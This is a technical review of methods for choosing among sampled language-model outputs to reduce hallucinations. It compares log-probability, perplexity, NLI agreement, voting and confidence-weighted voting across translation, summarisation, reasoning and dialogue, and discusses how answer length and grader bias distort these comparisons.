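Reranking by entailment raised the average COMET score from −0.63 to −0.07, and LaBSE raised it to −0.01. Three people then judged translations of 200 sentences, but they did not evaluate the translations selected by entailment. The share of correct translations was 20% originally, 49% with ALTI, 54% with COMET-QE and 56% with LaBSE. Each of these three methods reduced hallucinations by a factor of 2.5 to 3.

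Here too, the selected translations kept improving as Dale and colleagues generated more candidates, and their quality had not levelled off at ten. Beam search with Monte Carlo dropout gave a better pool of candidates than ordinary sampling or several forms of diverse beam search, which forces the partial outputs to differ.

Neither study tested agreement among the candidates. Tang, Chatterjee and Garg (2025) did so in *Mitigating Hallucinated Translations in Large Language Models with Hallucination-focused Preference Optimization*. They used ALMA-7B-R, a translation model of 7 billion parameters built on Llama 2, and generated 40 new candidates for each sentence that it had hallucinated on. The table shows how many of those hallucinations each method removed, averaged over translation from English into five languages:

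| How the translation was chosen | Hallucinations removed |
|---|---|
| Agreement between candidates, measured by overlapping character sequences | 97.1% |
| Agreement between candidates, measured by LaBSE | 98.2% |
| Similarity to the source, measured by LaBSE | 99.6% |

The two LaBSE rows use epsilon sampling, which excludes tokens below a fixed probability. Comparison with the source left 0.4% of the hallucinations, fewer than the 1.8% left by agreement. The margin may be inflated because the automatic grader also measured similarity between source and translation.

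These errors were unusually severe, and 58% to 86% of them, depending on the language, involved repeated phrases. Sampling again should easily avoid such failures, so success at removing them doesn't show that agreement can catch one wrong date in a fluent answer. Tang and colleagues did not include log-probability in their comparison of selection methods.

Müller and Sennrich compared translations selected by agreement among up to 100 samples with translations from beam search, which looks for probable text. They did not rank a single pool of samples by both agreement and probability. When a model trained only on medical text translated four other subjects, selecting by agreement reduced hallucinations and improved overall quality on two of the four. On familiar subjects, selecting by agreement approached the quality of beam search but did not exceed it.

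Their clearest result came from replacing some of the training translations with copies of the untranslated source, which taught the model to copy. When about 10% of the examples were copies, beam search copied in roughly half of its outputs, while agreement did so in less than 10%. Müller and Sennrich explain that agreement rejects a copy because it differs from most of the other samples. For the same reason, agreement favoured the ten phrasings of Tupelo over the single Memphis wording in the earlier example.

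### Summaries and newer models

Summarisation is closer to Wan and colleagues' task, since the model has to write in its own words without going beyond a document. In *Enhancing Factuality through Consensus and Consistency in Summarization*, Soetedjo, Sakai and colleagues (2026) generated 16 candidate summaries for each article and 64 more to compare them with. They used MENLI, an NLI-based metric, to measure agreement between summaries, and FENICE, an automatic factuality metric, to measure support from the article. They also combined the two scores, giving agreement 75% of the weight.

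The table shows scores from FIZZ, another metric that checks summaries against their source, where higher is better. The articles came from the CNN/DailyMail news collection, and the figures are averages over three older summarisation models:

| How the summary was chosen | Sampled candidates | Diverse beam search |
|---|---|---|
| No ranking | 39.4 | 68.4 |
| Agreement with other summaries | 47.3 | 60.6 |
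| Support from the article | 55.8 | 68.9 |
| Both combined | 52.4 | 65.9 |

Agreement improved the sampled summaries but made the beam-search ones worse, the opposite of what one would expect from the exception in the dialogue test. Checking the article directly scored highest in both columns, but that method has an advantage here because FENICE and FIZZ work similarly to it. Soetedjo and colleagues also report that people preferred the summaries chosen by their combined method to those from other systems. Their baselines were unranked summaries and source checks, and did not include log-probability.

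Fang, Nawrocki and colleagues at Meta (2026) also left out log-probability in *Reducing Hallucination in Enterprise AI Workflows via Hybrid Utility Minimum Bayes Risk*. Their method selects the answer most similar to the others in meaning and wording. They report that it beats Universal Self-Consistency, in which a language model picks the most consistent answer, on TruthfulQA and on LegalBench, a set of legal reasoning tasks. They compared it only with methods that work without access to a model's internals. Their production system also mixes answers from four different models, whose token probabilities would not be directly comparable.

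No published study appears to have repeated Wan and colleagues' comparison with models from 2025 or 2026. The closest substitute is Vashurin and colleagues' news-summary test, where selecting by probability also beat selecting by consistency. However, they ranked by total log-probability, and the greedy summary beat both selected samples.

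## Whether results on detecting hallucinations apply to ranking

Most recent experiments with token probability and agreement measure detection, so they show which score better flags doubtful answers across many questions. A different score may be best for ranking several answers to one question.

### Pairs of answers from different questions

Suppose an experiment takes one answer to each of 1,000 questions. AUROC compares every correct answer with every wrong one, so each comparison involves two different questions. Even with 30 answers to each question, only about one pair of answers in a thousand shares a question.

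Taubenfeld and colleagues' invented score, described earlier, is also perfectly calibrated (for example, 95% of the answers with a confidence of 0.95 are correct), but it only separates easy questions from hard ones.

A score can also rank answers well but detect hallucinations poorly. Suppose a model's correct and wrong answers have mean log-probabilities of −0.2 and −0.4 on one question, and −1.0 and −1.2 on another. The score ranks the correct answer first on both questions, but its AUROC is only 75%, because the wrong answer to the first question scores higher than the correct answer to the second. COMET-QE behaved somewhat like this in Guerreiro and colleagues' translation experiment, where it was a poor detector but the better ranker.

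To measure ranking ability separately, Taubenfeld and colleagues define within-question discrimination, or WQD:

WQD(c) = (1/N) Σ_q Σ_a Σ_b [c(a) > c(b)]

For each question q, a runs over the correct samples and b over the wrong ones. The bracket equals 1 when the correct sample has the higher confidence c and 0 otherwise, and N is the total number of pairs. The formula counts ties as 0, so the score in the easy-and-hard example would get 0%. If ties counted as half, as they do in AUROC, it would get 50%, which is chance level.

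Questions that a model always gets right or always gets wrong form no pairs, so they don't affect WQD. With 30 samples per question, 15 correct answers give 225 pairs and one correct answer gives 29. WQD therefore mostly reflects questions the model gets right about half the time.

### Confidence scores on reasoning problems

Taubenfeld and colleagues measured WQD for nine open-weight models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral families, with 2 to 123 billion parameters. They drew 30 samples for each of about 17,000 questions from four collections: GSM8K (maths), MATH (harder maths), MMLU-Pro (exam questions) and Big-Bench Hard (a mixture of reasoning tasks). Each sample contained reasoning followed by a final answer.

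One of their scores was the length-normalised probability of the reasoning and answer together, which ranks samples in the same order as mean log-probability. For another score, called P(True), the model rated its own response 0 or 1, and the score was the probability it gave to "1". Two simpler versions used only the rating the model output, which was 0 or 1 in one version and a number up to 100 in the other.

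| Score | Calibration error | Brier score | WQD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated rating, 0 or 1 | 0.005 | 0.187 | 52.2% |
| Stated rating, 0 to 100 | 0.046 | 0.173 | 56.1% |
| Length-normalised probability | 0.090 | 0.192 | 59.0% |
| P(True) | 0.030 | 0.182 | 62.3% |

Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and the share of correct answers. The Brier score is the average squared gap between an answer's confidence and its outcome, counted as 1 for correct and 0 for wrong. Lower is better for both. The stated rating of 0 or 1 was the best-calibrated score but the worst at ordering answers to the same question. Length-normalised probability had the worst calibration error and Brier score but the second-best WQD.

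This is strong evidence against choosing a ranking score by its calibration, but weaker evidence against choosing one by its AUROC, because calibration and detection also differ. For example, a score that gave every answer the model's average accuracy would be perfectly calibrated but couldn't distinguish hallucinations from correct answers.

A WQD of 59.0% is only a modest improvement on chance. Suppose a model answers a question correctly half the time and a developer draws two samples. Both are correct a quarter of the time, and exactly one is correct half the time. A score that picks the correct answer from a mixed pair 59% of the time raises accuracy from 50% to 54.5%. Ranking by P(True) raises it to about 56%.

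Results also differed widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. For P(True), WQD averaged over the nine models was 57.4% on Big-Bench Hard and 67.7% on GSM8K. Individual results ranged from 53.5% for the largest Qwen model on Big-Bench Hard to 81.4% for the 22-billion-parameter Mistral model on GSM8K.

To learn what the confidence scores reflected, Taubenfeld and colleagues had two doctoral students read 90 MMLU-Pro responses without seeing the scores. The students found signs of poor reasoning in 67% of low-confidence responses and 33% of high-confidence ones. In many of the low-confidence responses, the model had reached a result that was not among the options or had left a calculation unfinished. A one-line answer that gives a false birthplace shows no reasoning, so these WQD figures may not hold for factual questions.

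### Voting as agreement without an NLI model

Taubenfeld and colleagues tested majority voting, which is a form of agreement, but not an NLI score. When a problem has a short final answer, a program can extract that answer from each sample and count exact matches. This amounts to an agreement score in which entailment is 1 between identical answers and 0 between different ones.

*Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang et al., 2023) introduced this kind of voting for written-out reasoning. Voting raised accuracy over ordinary step-by-step prompting by 17.9 points on GSM8K, 11.0 on the maths problems in SVAMP and 3.9 on the science questions in ARC-Challenge. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that Google's PaLM-540B scored 56.5% on GSM8K with a single chain of reasoning and 74.4% with a vote among 40.

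Voting can work even when most samples are wrong. If 30% of the samples give the correct answer and the other 70% divide evenly among ten wrong answers, each wrong answer gets only 7% of the votes, so the correct answer wins. Arithmetic errors are often spread across many answers in this way, but errors caused by false beliefs may not be.

Returning the single most probable sample works less well than voting on these problems. Li, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Generate a Better Answer by Aggregating Their Own Responses*, cite Wang et al. for the finding that it does substantially worse. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiments, described earlier, voting beat choosing the sample with the highest mean log-probability by about 20 points for Qwen2.5-3B but by half a point for Llama 3.2 3B.

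This is probably because a sample may contain hundreds of tokens of reasoning and only a few tokens of answer, so mean log-probability mostly measures how predictable the reasoning was. It also scores each sample separately, so a correct answer doesn't score higher when the model reaches it through several lines of reasoning.

### Using confidence as a voting weight

Probability can still help as a weight, although when Wang et al. added up the length-normalised probabilities of the samples behind each answer, accuracy was about the same as with plain voting. Taubenfeld et al. attribute this to the samples having similar scores. If nearly all of them score between 0.80 and 0.85, for example, they count almost equally.

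Their own method, confidence-informed self-consistency or CISC, stretches the differences before the vote. It gives sample i the weight

w_i = exp(c_i/T) / Σ_j exp(c_j/T)

where c_i is the sample's confidence. The system adds up the weights of the samples behind each answer and returns the answer with the highest total. T is a temperature for the vote, separate from the one used to generate the samples. At T = 0.05, a sample with a confidence of 0.85 counts 2.7 times as much as one with 0.80. A very high T turns the method into a plain vote, and a T close to zero makes it return the single most confident sample.

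In the Elvis Presley example, the choice of temperature T changes which answer wins. Suppose a program extracts the place from each answer, so that A and B both count as votes for Tupelo. The length-normalised probabilities are 0.61 for A, 0.41 for B, 0.74 for the Memphis answer and 0.30 for the Mississippi answer. At T = 1, Tupelo wins with 49% of the weight to Memphis's 31%. At T = 0.1, Memphis wins with 76%. Memphis overtakes Tupelo when T falls below about 0.32.

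Taubenfeld and colleagues chose T separately for each model and confidence score, using labelled answers to 10% of the questions. The table shows the relative change in accuracy compared with a plain vote among the same number of samples, averaged over all models and datasets:

| How the answer was chosen | 5 samples | 10 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Vote weighted by length-normalised probability | +1.1% | +0.8% |
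| Vote weighted by P(True) | +1.6% | +1.1% |
| Plain vote, with P(True) breaking ties | +1.3% | +0.7% |
| Single sample with the highest P(True) | −1.9% | −4.5% |

These gains are relative to the plain vote's accuracy, so a 1.1% gain on an accuracy of 70% is less than one percentage point. The savings in computation were larger. A plain vote needed 14.6 samples on average to match ten samples weighted by length-normalised probability, and 18.6 to match ten weighted by P(True).

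Choosing the single sample with the highest P(True) did worse than voting, and the gap widened as the number of samples grew. Length-normalised probability had lower within-question discrimination (WQD) than P(True), so choosing one sample by probability would probably have done even worse. For reasoning problems with short final answers, the evidence favours using agreement as the main signal and probability as a modest correction. In dialogue, however, Wan and colleagues found that probability was better than agreement for choosing among sampled replies.

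Li, Feng and colleagues list voting as not applicable to conversation or code, where two good answers seldom match exactly. They instead show the model three of its answers and have it write a new one. On MT-Bench, a conversation test that GPT-4 marks out of ten, this raised GPT-4o mini's score from 8.95 with greedy decoding to 9.13. Asking the model to pick one of the three gave 8.84, lower than greedy decoding. These marks measure overall quality, so they don't show which method reduces hallucination.

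### Perplexity and NLI across 17 datasets

*OpenHalDet*, the benchmark that Li and colleagues published in June 2026, compares perplexity with an NLI score under identical conditions. They took one response to each prompt from Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, and used GPT-4o mini to label the responses. For the NLI score, they drew five more samples and used SelfCheckGPT-NLI, which measures contradiction instead of entailment.

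The table shows AUROC averaged over the four models:

| Task | Perplexity | SelfCheckGPT-NLI | Models for which perplexity led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering (8 datasets) | 70.3% | 67.2% | 4 of 4 |
| Answers based on retrieved documents | 68.9% | 67.4% | 3 of 4 |
| News summaries | 57.9% | 63.1% | 0 of 4 |
| Maths (2 datasets) | 71.4% | 71.7% | 1 of 4 |
| Science problems | 59.0% | 53.0% | 3 of 4 |
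| Code (2 datasets) | 60.9% | 58.4% | 2 of 4 |
| Calls to software tools | 76.9% | 64.0% | 3 of 4 |
| Multilingual reading | 70.5% | 68.5% | 3 of 4 |

Perplexity led in 19 of the 32 combinations of task and model, and NLI led in the other 13. Perplexity averaged 68.2% across all datasets and models, and NLI averaged 65.5%. Li and colleagues also ran seven datasets with Llama 3.3 70B, and perplexity led on six of them.

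Some of these leads could be due to chance. NLI beat perplexity on Llama 3.1 8B's summaries by only 0.02 points. Its lead on Llama 3.2 3B's summaries was larger, at 70.0% against 57.9%, but with only 200 summaries the 95% confidence intervals overlapped (62.7% to 76.8% for NLI and 49.8% to 66.0% for perplexity). One of the two code datasets had just 33 test examples.

The AUROCs near 50% need extra caution because Li and colleagues used the test data to set the direction of each score. None of the AUROCs they report is below 50%. A score that pointed slightly the wrong way could therefore appear slightly better than chance. A developer ranking new answers has to fix the direction in advance, so NLI's 53.0% on science problems is little reason to use it there.

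The running times measured for detection don't carry over to ranking either. On Llama 3.2 3B, processing 100 examples took 4.5 seconds with perplexity and 441 seconds with SelfCheckGPT-NLI. A method that compared the same samples only by their words took 435 seconds, so generating the samples took nearly all of the time. A developer who ranks candidates has to generate them anyway, so perplexity would save only the time spent on NLI comparisons.

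### Short questions and the tuned ensemble

In other detection experiments, comparing samples worked better than using probabilities. SelfCheckGPT's original test used GPT-3-written biographies, which contain many separate facts to check. Bouchard and colleagues later found that claim-by-claim entailment did much better than length-normalised probability on biographies from newer models.

With shorter answers, the difference is smaller. Bouchard and Chauhan (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models*, tested several confidence scores on 1,000 questions from each of six datasets. For every question they drew one answer to evaluate and 15 more for comparison. The table gives their results for Gemini 1.0 Pro as F1, which combines the share of accepted answers that are correct with the share of correct answers that the method accepts:

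| Dataset | Best comparison of samples | Best token-probability score | Tuned ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSQA (common sense) | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| NQ-Open (facts) | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| PopQA (facts) | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| AI2-ARC (science) | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| GSM8K (maths) | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.62 |
| SVAMP (maths) | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

Comparing samples scored higher than token probability on all six datasets. But the first column shows the best of six methods and the second the best of only two, so the first had more chances of a high score. High F1 scores can also be misleading. Gemini answered about 70% of the SVAMP questions correctly, so accepting every answer would give an F1 of 0.82.

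A more serious problem for ranking is that the best method of comparing samples on four of the six datasets was a version of semantic entropy, which cannot rank candidates. Among the token-probability scores, the probability of the least likely token was best on four datasets and length-normalised probability on only two.

The tuned ensemble is a weighted average of the individual scores, including ratings from language models acting as judges. Bouchard and Chauhan chose the weights using answers already labelled correct or wrong. The ensemble had a higher F1 score than both other columns only on GSM8K. It tied for first on two datasets and came slightly behind on three.

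Weights chosen for detection may also be wrong for ranking. Suppose an ensemble gives 80% of its weight to semantic entropy and 20% to length-normalised probability. The entropy term adds the same amount to every candidate for a prompt, so probability alone determines the order. To rank answers, a developer should tune the weights on pairs of answers to the same question, or on the accuracy of the answers the system selects.

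The same difference affects the gains from filtering. On NQ-Open, Gemini's accuracy was 28% overall and 63% among answers that the best comparison method scored above 0.6. Much of such a gain can come from dropping hard questions, which a ranking system can't do if it has to return an answer to every question.

### Does a source passage explain the split?

Wan and colleagues' models had a passage in the prompt, which affects every token's probability. This suggests a simple rule: use probability when there is a passage and agreement when there isn't. Li and colleagues' results for individual datasets allow a rough check, because some of their tasks include a passage and others do not. The table again shows average AUROC over the four main models:

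| Type of task | Passage? | Perplexity | SelfCheckGPT-NLI | Comparisons in which perplexity led |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open questions | No | 72.2% | 76.1% | 1 of 8 |
| Multiple-choice questions | No | 72.2% | 62.2% | 8 of 8 |
| Questions about a passage | Yes | 68.4% | 65.3% | 11 of 16 |
| Answers based on retrieved documents | Yes | 68.9% | 67.4% | 3 of 4 |
| Multilingual reading, multiple choice | Yes | 70.5% | 68.5% | 3 of 4 |
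| News summaries | Yes | 57.9% | 63.1% | 0 of 4 |

The rule fits some of these results. NLI did better on open questions without a passage, and perplexity did better in 17 of the 28 comparisons with a passage. But perplexity also did better in every comparison on multiple-choice questions without a passage. NLI did better on every set of news summaries, even though the model was given the article. It was also ahead for all four models on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several passages, though for one model the lead was only 0.01 points.

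The form of the answer explains the multiple-choice results better. Perplexity led in 11 of the 12 multiple-choice comparisons, with or without a passage. A letter has no paraphrases, and five samples give only a rough estimate of the probability the model assigns to it. Open questions and summaries allow many wordings, which should favour a method that compares meanings.

The form of the answers doesn't fully explain the results either. Dialogue replies also allow many wordings, yet log-probability ranked them better in Wan and colleagues' experiment. Model size may matter too. With Llama 3.3 70B, perplexity beat NLI on both sets of open questions, by 78.8% to 72.0% on TriviaQA and 65.8% to 62.8% on TruthfulQA. On news summaries, Vashurin and colleagues found that probability did far better than similarity, the opposite of Li and colleagues' result, but the two groups used different comparison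 methods and graders. The presence of a source passage is therefore at most part of the explanation.

### Using detection results to choose a ranking score

Detection experiments can still help rule methods out. If an NLI model can't compare pieces of code or calls to software tools well enough to flag wrong ones, it is unlikely to rank them well. The experiments also show that both kinds of score carry some information about correctness on current models, which Wan and colleagues could not establish with their small dialogue models.

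Which of the two scores does better is less likely to carry over from detection to ranking, because the change should affect them differently. The agreement score works in detection partly because it is low on hard questions, where all the samples disagree. In Vashurin and colleagues' tests, a single disagreement value for the whole prompt did about four-fifths as well as the answer's own similarity to the samples. Ranking can't use such a value, because it is the same for every candidate and ranking depends only on the differences between them.

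Log-probability may lose less of its usefulness than entailment agreement when the task changes from detection to ranking. Some questions call for rare names or unusual phrasing, which lowers the probability of every answer and makes answers to different questions harder to compare. Candidate answers to the same question share much of this effect. This would fit the dialogue results, but the reasoning experiments show that it can't be a general rule, since long solutions to the same question still differ in wording, which affects their probability.

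A developer can test both scores by sampling several answers to each of a few hundred typical prompts, labelling each answer correct or wrong, and computing WQD for each score. Only prompts with both correct and wrong answers affect WQD. If every prompt matters equally, computing WQD for each prompt and averaging the results is better, because the original formula gives more weight to prompts whose answers are more evenly split between correct and wrong.

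The test should also measure the accuracy of the top-ranked answer. Suppose a pool has five correct and five wrong candidates, and a score ranks one wrong answer first, then the five correct ones, then the other four wrong ones. It orders 20 of the 25 pairs correctly, for a WQD of 80%, but the user still gets a wrong answer.

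## How answer length and the grader affect the comparison

Even a test that compares several answers to the same question can be wrong about whether log-probability or agreement works better. A score may rank answers higher for reasons that have little to do with accuracy, such as their length or how much of the passage they copy. If the grader has the same bias, the score looks better than it is.

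### Why averaging can favour long answers

Dividing the summed log-probability by answer length exactly cancels the sum's penalty on long answers only if tokens are equally predictable in long and short answers, and often they aren't. The first tokens of an answer may determine its claim, while later tokens finish names, repeat earlier words or fill in grammar.

Suppose the first five tokens of every answer have a probability of 50% each and all later tokens have 90%:

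| Length | Sum of logs | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | −3.99 | −0.40 |
| 40 tokens | −7.15 | −0.18 |

The sum favours the short answer and the mean favours the long one, although both begin with the same amount of guessing.

In *UNCERTAINTY-LINE*, Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025) measured how uncertainty scores change with answer length in translation into English, news summaries (XSum) and school maths (GSM8K). They ran Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B on all three tasks and EuroLLM 9B on translation only. Uncertainty measured by total log-probability rose with length in all 28 combinations of model and dataset. Perplexity, which averages log-probability over tokens, fell with length in all 28, and the trend was statistically significant in 26. On Llama's news summaries, the slope was 0.14 for total log-probability and −0.26 for perplexity on a normalised scale, so averaging reversed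 the length effect and made it larger.

The direction of the length trend can differ for short answers. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), a re-evaluation of hallucination detectors on three question sets, reports that perplexity correlated with answer length at +0.84 for Llama 3.1 8B and −0.42 for Mistral 7B, so a developer has to measure the trend for each model and task.

### Subtracting the length trend

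The correction that Vashurin and colleagues propose takes a set of earlier answers and fits a straight line that predicts uncertainty from length. It then subtracts the prediction from each new answer's uncertainty u:

corrected u = u − (α·length + β)

Here α is the slope of the line and β is its intercept. The result shows whether an answer is more or less uncertain than usual for its length. Fitting the line doesn't require correctness labels.

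Suppose a candidate's uncertainty is its negative mean log-probability, and a fitted line predicts that uncertainty as 0.60 − 0.01·length. A 10-token candidate has an uncertainty of 0.45 and a 30-token candidate has 0.35, so the long one ranks first. The line predicts 0.50 for the short candidate and 0.30 for the long one. Subtracting these predictions gives the short candidate −0.05 and the long one +0.05, so the short one now ranks first.

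The intercept is the same for every candidate, so the correction can affect a ranking only through differences in length. It would barely change the relative scores of the four answers about Elvis Presley, which are all seven or eight tokens long, and the false Memphis answer would still rank first.

In some experiments, correcting for length changed which signal did better. The table shows Llama's prediction-rejection ratio (PRR), where higher is better. The similarity score measures how many words the samples share, and the translation rows use COMET to measure quality.

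| Test | Perplexity | Perplexity, corrected | Similarity | Similarity, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian to English (2014 test) | 0.37 | **0.53** | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| German to English (2019 test) | 0.41 | **0.46** | **0.46** | 0.40 |
| XSum (news summaries) | **0.37** | **0.37** | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 0.30 | **0.38** | 0.36 | 0.36 |

Across all three models, similarity beat perplexity in eight of the 24 translation comparisons before correction for length. After correction, perplexity led in 23 and tied in one. The maths result was less consistent, since similarity stayed ahead for Gemma, by 0.39 to 0.36. These results show that a length trend can change which score leads in a close comparison, but they can't show which score ranks candidates better, because this similarity score gives one value per prompt and doesn't use entailment.

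More flexible curves did not consistently improve on a straight line. The gains from correction also depended on the score. In translation, when COMET measured quality, correction raised PRR by an average of 0.09 for total log-probability and 0.05 for perplexity, but barely changed it for word similarity.

Entailment agreement may need its own correction for length, at least when the candidate is the premise, because this favours longer, more detailed answers.

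### When longer answers really are less accurate

Removing every length trend would be a mistake where length carries information about accuracy. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, asked GPT-4o for biographies of the same 183 people at several lengths. The share of correct claims fell from 94.5% at about 100 words to 90.5% at about 500 words. For descriptions of 140 other subjects, it fell from 98.1% to 96.9%.

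Zhao and colleagues attribute most of the decline in accuracy to the model running out of well-learned facts and moving on to less certain ones. Early mistakes did not explain it. When they put an error into the first sentence of a biography and let the model continue, the later sentences were about as accurate as before (91.2% against 90.8%). If mean log-probability rises with length on such a task, it will favour the longer, less accurate biographies.

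For tasks like this, Vashurin and colleagues fit a second line that predicts quality from length, and subtract that prediction as well. Answers whose length usually goes with good quality then get lower uncertainty scores. This keeps the useful part of the length trend, but it requires graded answers and a common scale for uncertainty and quality. On GSM8K, longer solutions had lower perplexity but were less often correct, which may be why perplexity improved so much as an uncertainty measure there.

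A line relating uncertainty to length may also be wrong for ranking if it is fitted to answers to different questions. Long answers in such data often come from harder or broader questions, whereas candidates for one prompt differ in length for other reasons. A developer can avoid this problem by subtracting each prompt's average length and average uncertainty from the values for its answers before fitting the line.

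Answer length doesn't always distort the scores. On RAGTruth, Agnimo and colleagues found hallucinations in 27% of the shortest fifth of one model's answers and 85% of the longest fifth, but the uncertainty scores they tested showed no recurring dependence on length.

A simple check is to compare a score with answer length alone. *UMAS* (2026), which introduces an uncertainty score for systems of several cooperating AI agents, reports an AUROC of 66.3% for length across 20 settings. A score that can't beat 66.3% in those settings adds little to counting tokens. Length's AUROC fell to 56.0% when the comparison included only answers of similar length. Dividing by length doesn't always help, since using per-token log-probabilities lowered the new score's AUROC in the *UMAS* experiments.

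### When the score and the grader share a bias

An experiment needs labels that say which answers are correct, and those labels contain errors. Random errors do limited harm. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, prove what happens when a grader's mistakes are unrelated to the confidence score. Their result simplifies to

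measured AUROC = 50% + (true AUROC − 50%) × (a + b − 1)

Here a is the share of answers labelled correct that really are correct, and b is the share of answers labelled wrong that really are wrong. If both are 90%, a true AUROC of 80% is measured as 74%, and one of 70% is measured as 66%. The measured scores are lower than the true ones but stay in the same order.

The order of the methods can change when the grader's mistakes are related to the score. If a grader tends to mark confident answers as correct even when they are wrong, the measured AUROC is too high. If it tends to mark confident answers as wrong even when they are correct, the measured AUROC is too low. Testing more answers doesn't help, because every new batch has the same bias.

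Suppose an experiment has 100 correct and 100 wrong answers, and half of each group is short. A score that ranks short answers above long ones has a true AUROC of 50%. Now suppose the grader marks 20 of the 50 long correct answers as wrong and labels every other answer correctly. The answers labelled correct are now 63% short and those labelled wrong are 42% short, so the useless score appears to have an AUROC of 60%.

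ROUGE-L, a common automatic grader, can give a correct answer a low score for being long. It compares an answer with a reference by the longest sequence of words they share, and its usual version penalises extra words. If the reference is "Tupelo", the answer "He was born in Tupelo, Mississippi" scores 0.29. Many experiments count anything below 0.3 as a hallucination, so this true answer would fail, while the shorter "Presley's birthplace was Tupelo" would pass.

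### How the grader changed the winner

Santilli and colleagues tested eight confidence scores with seven graders, using four models of about 7 billion parameters and four sets of questions. The graders included measures of word overlap, comparisons of vectors, and two model-based methods: AlignScore and Qwen2.5-72B prompted to compare each answer with the reference.

Changing only the grader changed how the confidence scores ranked against each other, and total probability and perplexity shifted especially far. Token and character counts did about as well as real confidence scores under the word-overlap and vector graders, but they ranked last under the two model-based graders.

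To see which graders to trust, Santilli and colleagues had four people label each of 450 answers. The model-based graders agreed best with the human labels. Several of the others depended heavily on the cut-off between right and wrong answers, and the best cut-off varied between datasets.

*The Illusion of Progress* gives a clear case of the winner changing. The AUROC figures are for Mistral 7B without example answers in the prompt:

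| Questions | Score | Graded by ROUGE-L | Graded by GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Perplexity | **84.3%** | 62.7% |
| TriviaQA | Semantic entropy | 72.6% | **70.7%** |
| NQ-Open | Perplexity | **85.2%** | 58.4% |
| NQ-Open | Semantic entropy | 83.6% | **72.9%** |

Probability appears to be the better detector with ROUGE-L as the grader, but comparing samples is clearly better with the model-based grader. For Llama 3.1 8B, semantic entropy performed best with both graders on all three question sets, so the choice of grader matters more for some models than others.

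In a human check of 200 answers, agreement with people was 0.72 for GPT-4o mini and 0.14 for ROUGE-L. The sample deliberately included many answers on which the two graders disagreed, so it probably exaggerates how bad ROUGE-L is on ordinary answers. Length still helped predict whether an answer was correct when GPT-4o mini was the grader. For Mistral, when the prompt included example answers, the average length of ten samples had an AUROC of 71.3%, compared with 63.5% for perplexity and 73.2% for semantic entropy.

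Santilli and colleagues recommend model-based graders but advise checking them against human labels on each new task. They tested only question answering, where each question has a single reference answer. They also warn against using the same model for the confidence score and the grading, because its mistakes could then affect both. The errors of model-based graders can also vary with answer length. In *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026), an external judge's errors were weakly correlated with output length (0.17).

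A grader and a ranking score may share biases other than length. Santilli and colleagues suggest that rare words could both lower an answer's probability and make a word-overlap grader more likely to reject it, which would favor log-probability over agreement in a comparison. AlignScore could instead favor agreement, because its training data includes NLI examples and it may therefore make some of the same mistakes as the NLI model used to compute agreement. The OpenHalDet benchmark labels answers with GPT-4o mini instead of word overlap.

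### Copying the passage in dialogue

In passage-grounded dialogue, log-probability and the grader are likely to share a bias toward copied text. Once a model has started to repeat a phrase from the passage, it usually assigns high probability to the rest of the phrase. Suppose a 20-token reply has ten copied tokens at 95% probability and ten others at 60%. Its mean log-probability is −0.28, while a faithful paraphrase with every token at 60% has a mean of −0.51. If the grader also prefers copied text, log-probability will look better at finding faithful replies than it is.

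Wan and colleagues report no control for copying or length, so this explanation of log-probability's lead in their experiment is an inference. There is good evidence that other faithfulness graders depend on copying. Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto (2022), in *Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation*, compared entailment-based graders with human judgements and with density, the average length of the word sequences that a text copies from its source:

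| Grader | Task | Correlation with people | Correlation with density |
|---|---|---|---|
| FactCC | News summaries | 0.36 | 0.59 |
| DAE | News summaries | 0.38 | 0.76 |
| MNLI+Adv | Dialogue about a passage | 0.37 | 0.51 |

The scores from all three graders tracked copying more closely than they tracked human judgement. Some of this is reasonable, because copying tends to make a text more faithful. But copied words can still form a false statement. The reply in the earlier example mixed up two facts from its passage and credited Guns N' Roses with over 100 million albums.

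The problem is worst when the texts being compared copy about equally little. Durmus and colleagues measured how often each grader ranked two summarisation systems in the same order as people did. DAE matched the human order for 80% of all pairs, but for only 38% of pairs in which both systems were faithful and copied little. A grader they trained not to rely on density matched it for 85% of all pairs and 59% of that subset.

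Graders can also favor predictable text in general, as log-probability ranking does. On PersonaChat conversations, the scores of the dialogue-quality grader MAUDE correlated more strongly with GPT-2 perplexity (0.37) than with human ratings (0.30).

FaithCritic, the grader in Wan and colleagues' experiment, may be less affected by copying. Dziri, Kamalloo and colleagues (2022), in *FaithDial*, trained it on about 14,000 hallucinated replies and 20,000 faithful ones. Annotators wrote many of the faithful replies under instructions to paraphrase the passage and not copy it. Dziri and colleagues also tested four versions of the model T5 trained on FaithDial. FaithCritic flagged 5.7% of replies as hallucinated for the version whose replies shared the most words with the passage, the highest rate of the four, and 1.4% for the version whose replies shared the fewest. These are averages for whole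 models, so FaithCritic could still give a better grade to the more heavily copied of two replies to the same prompt.

A different shared bias could favour agreement, because FaithCritic and the NLI model that produces the agreement scores are both based on RoBERTa-large. Dziri and colleagues found that a RoBERTa-large model trained only on general NLI examples classified 81.6% of FaithCritic's test data correctly, compared with 86.5% for FaithCritic itself. The two models may therefore misclassify the same sentences. For example, if neither model detects a changed number, a false reply could get a high agreement score and then pass FaithCritic. This bias can't explain why log-probability did better, and it may have made the margin look smaller.

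FaithCritic's labels also differ greatly from people's. The table shows the share of hallucinated replies from T5 after training on FaithDial. People judged 200 sampled replies per dataset.

| Dataset | FaithCritic | People |
|---|---|---|
| FaithDial | 4.3% | 23.2% |
| CMU-DoG | 21.8% | 48.4% |
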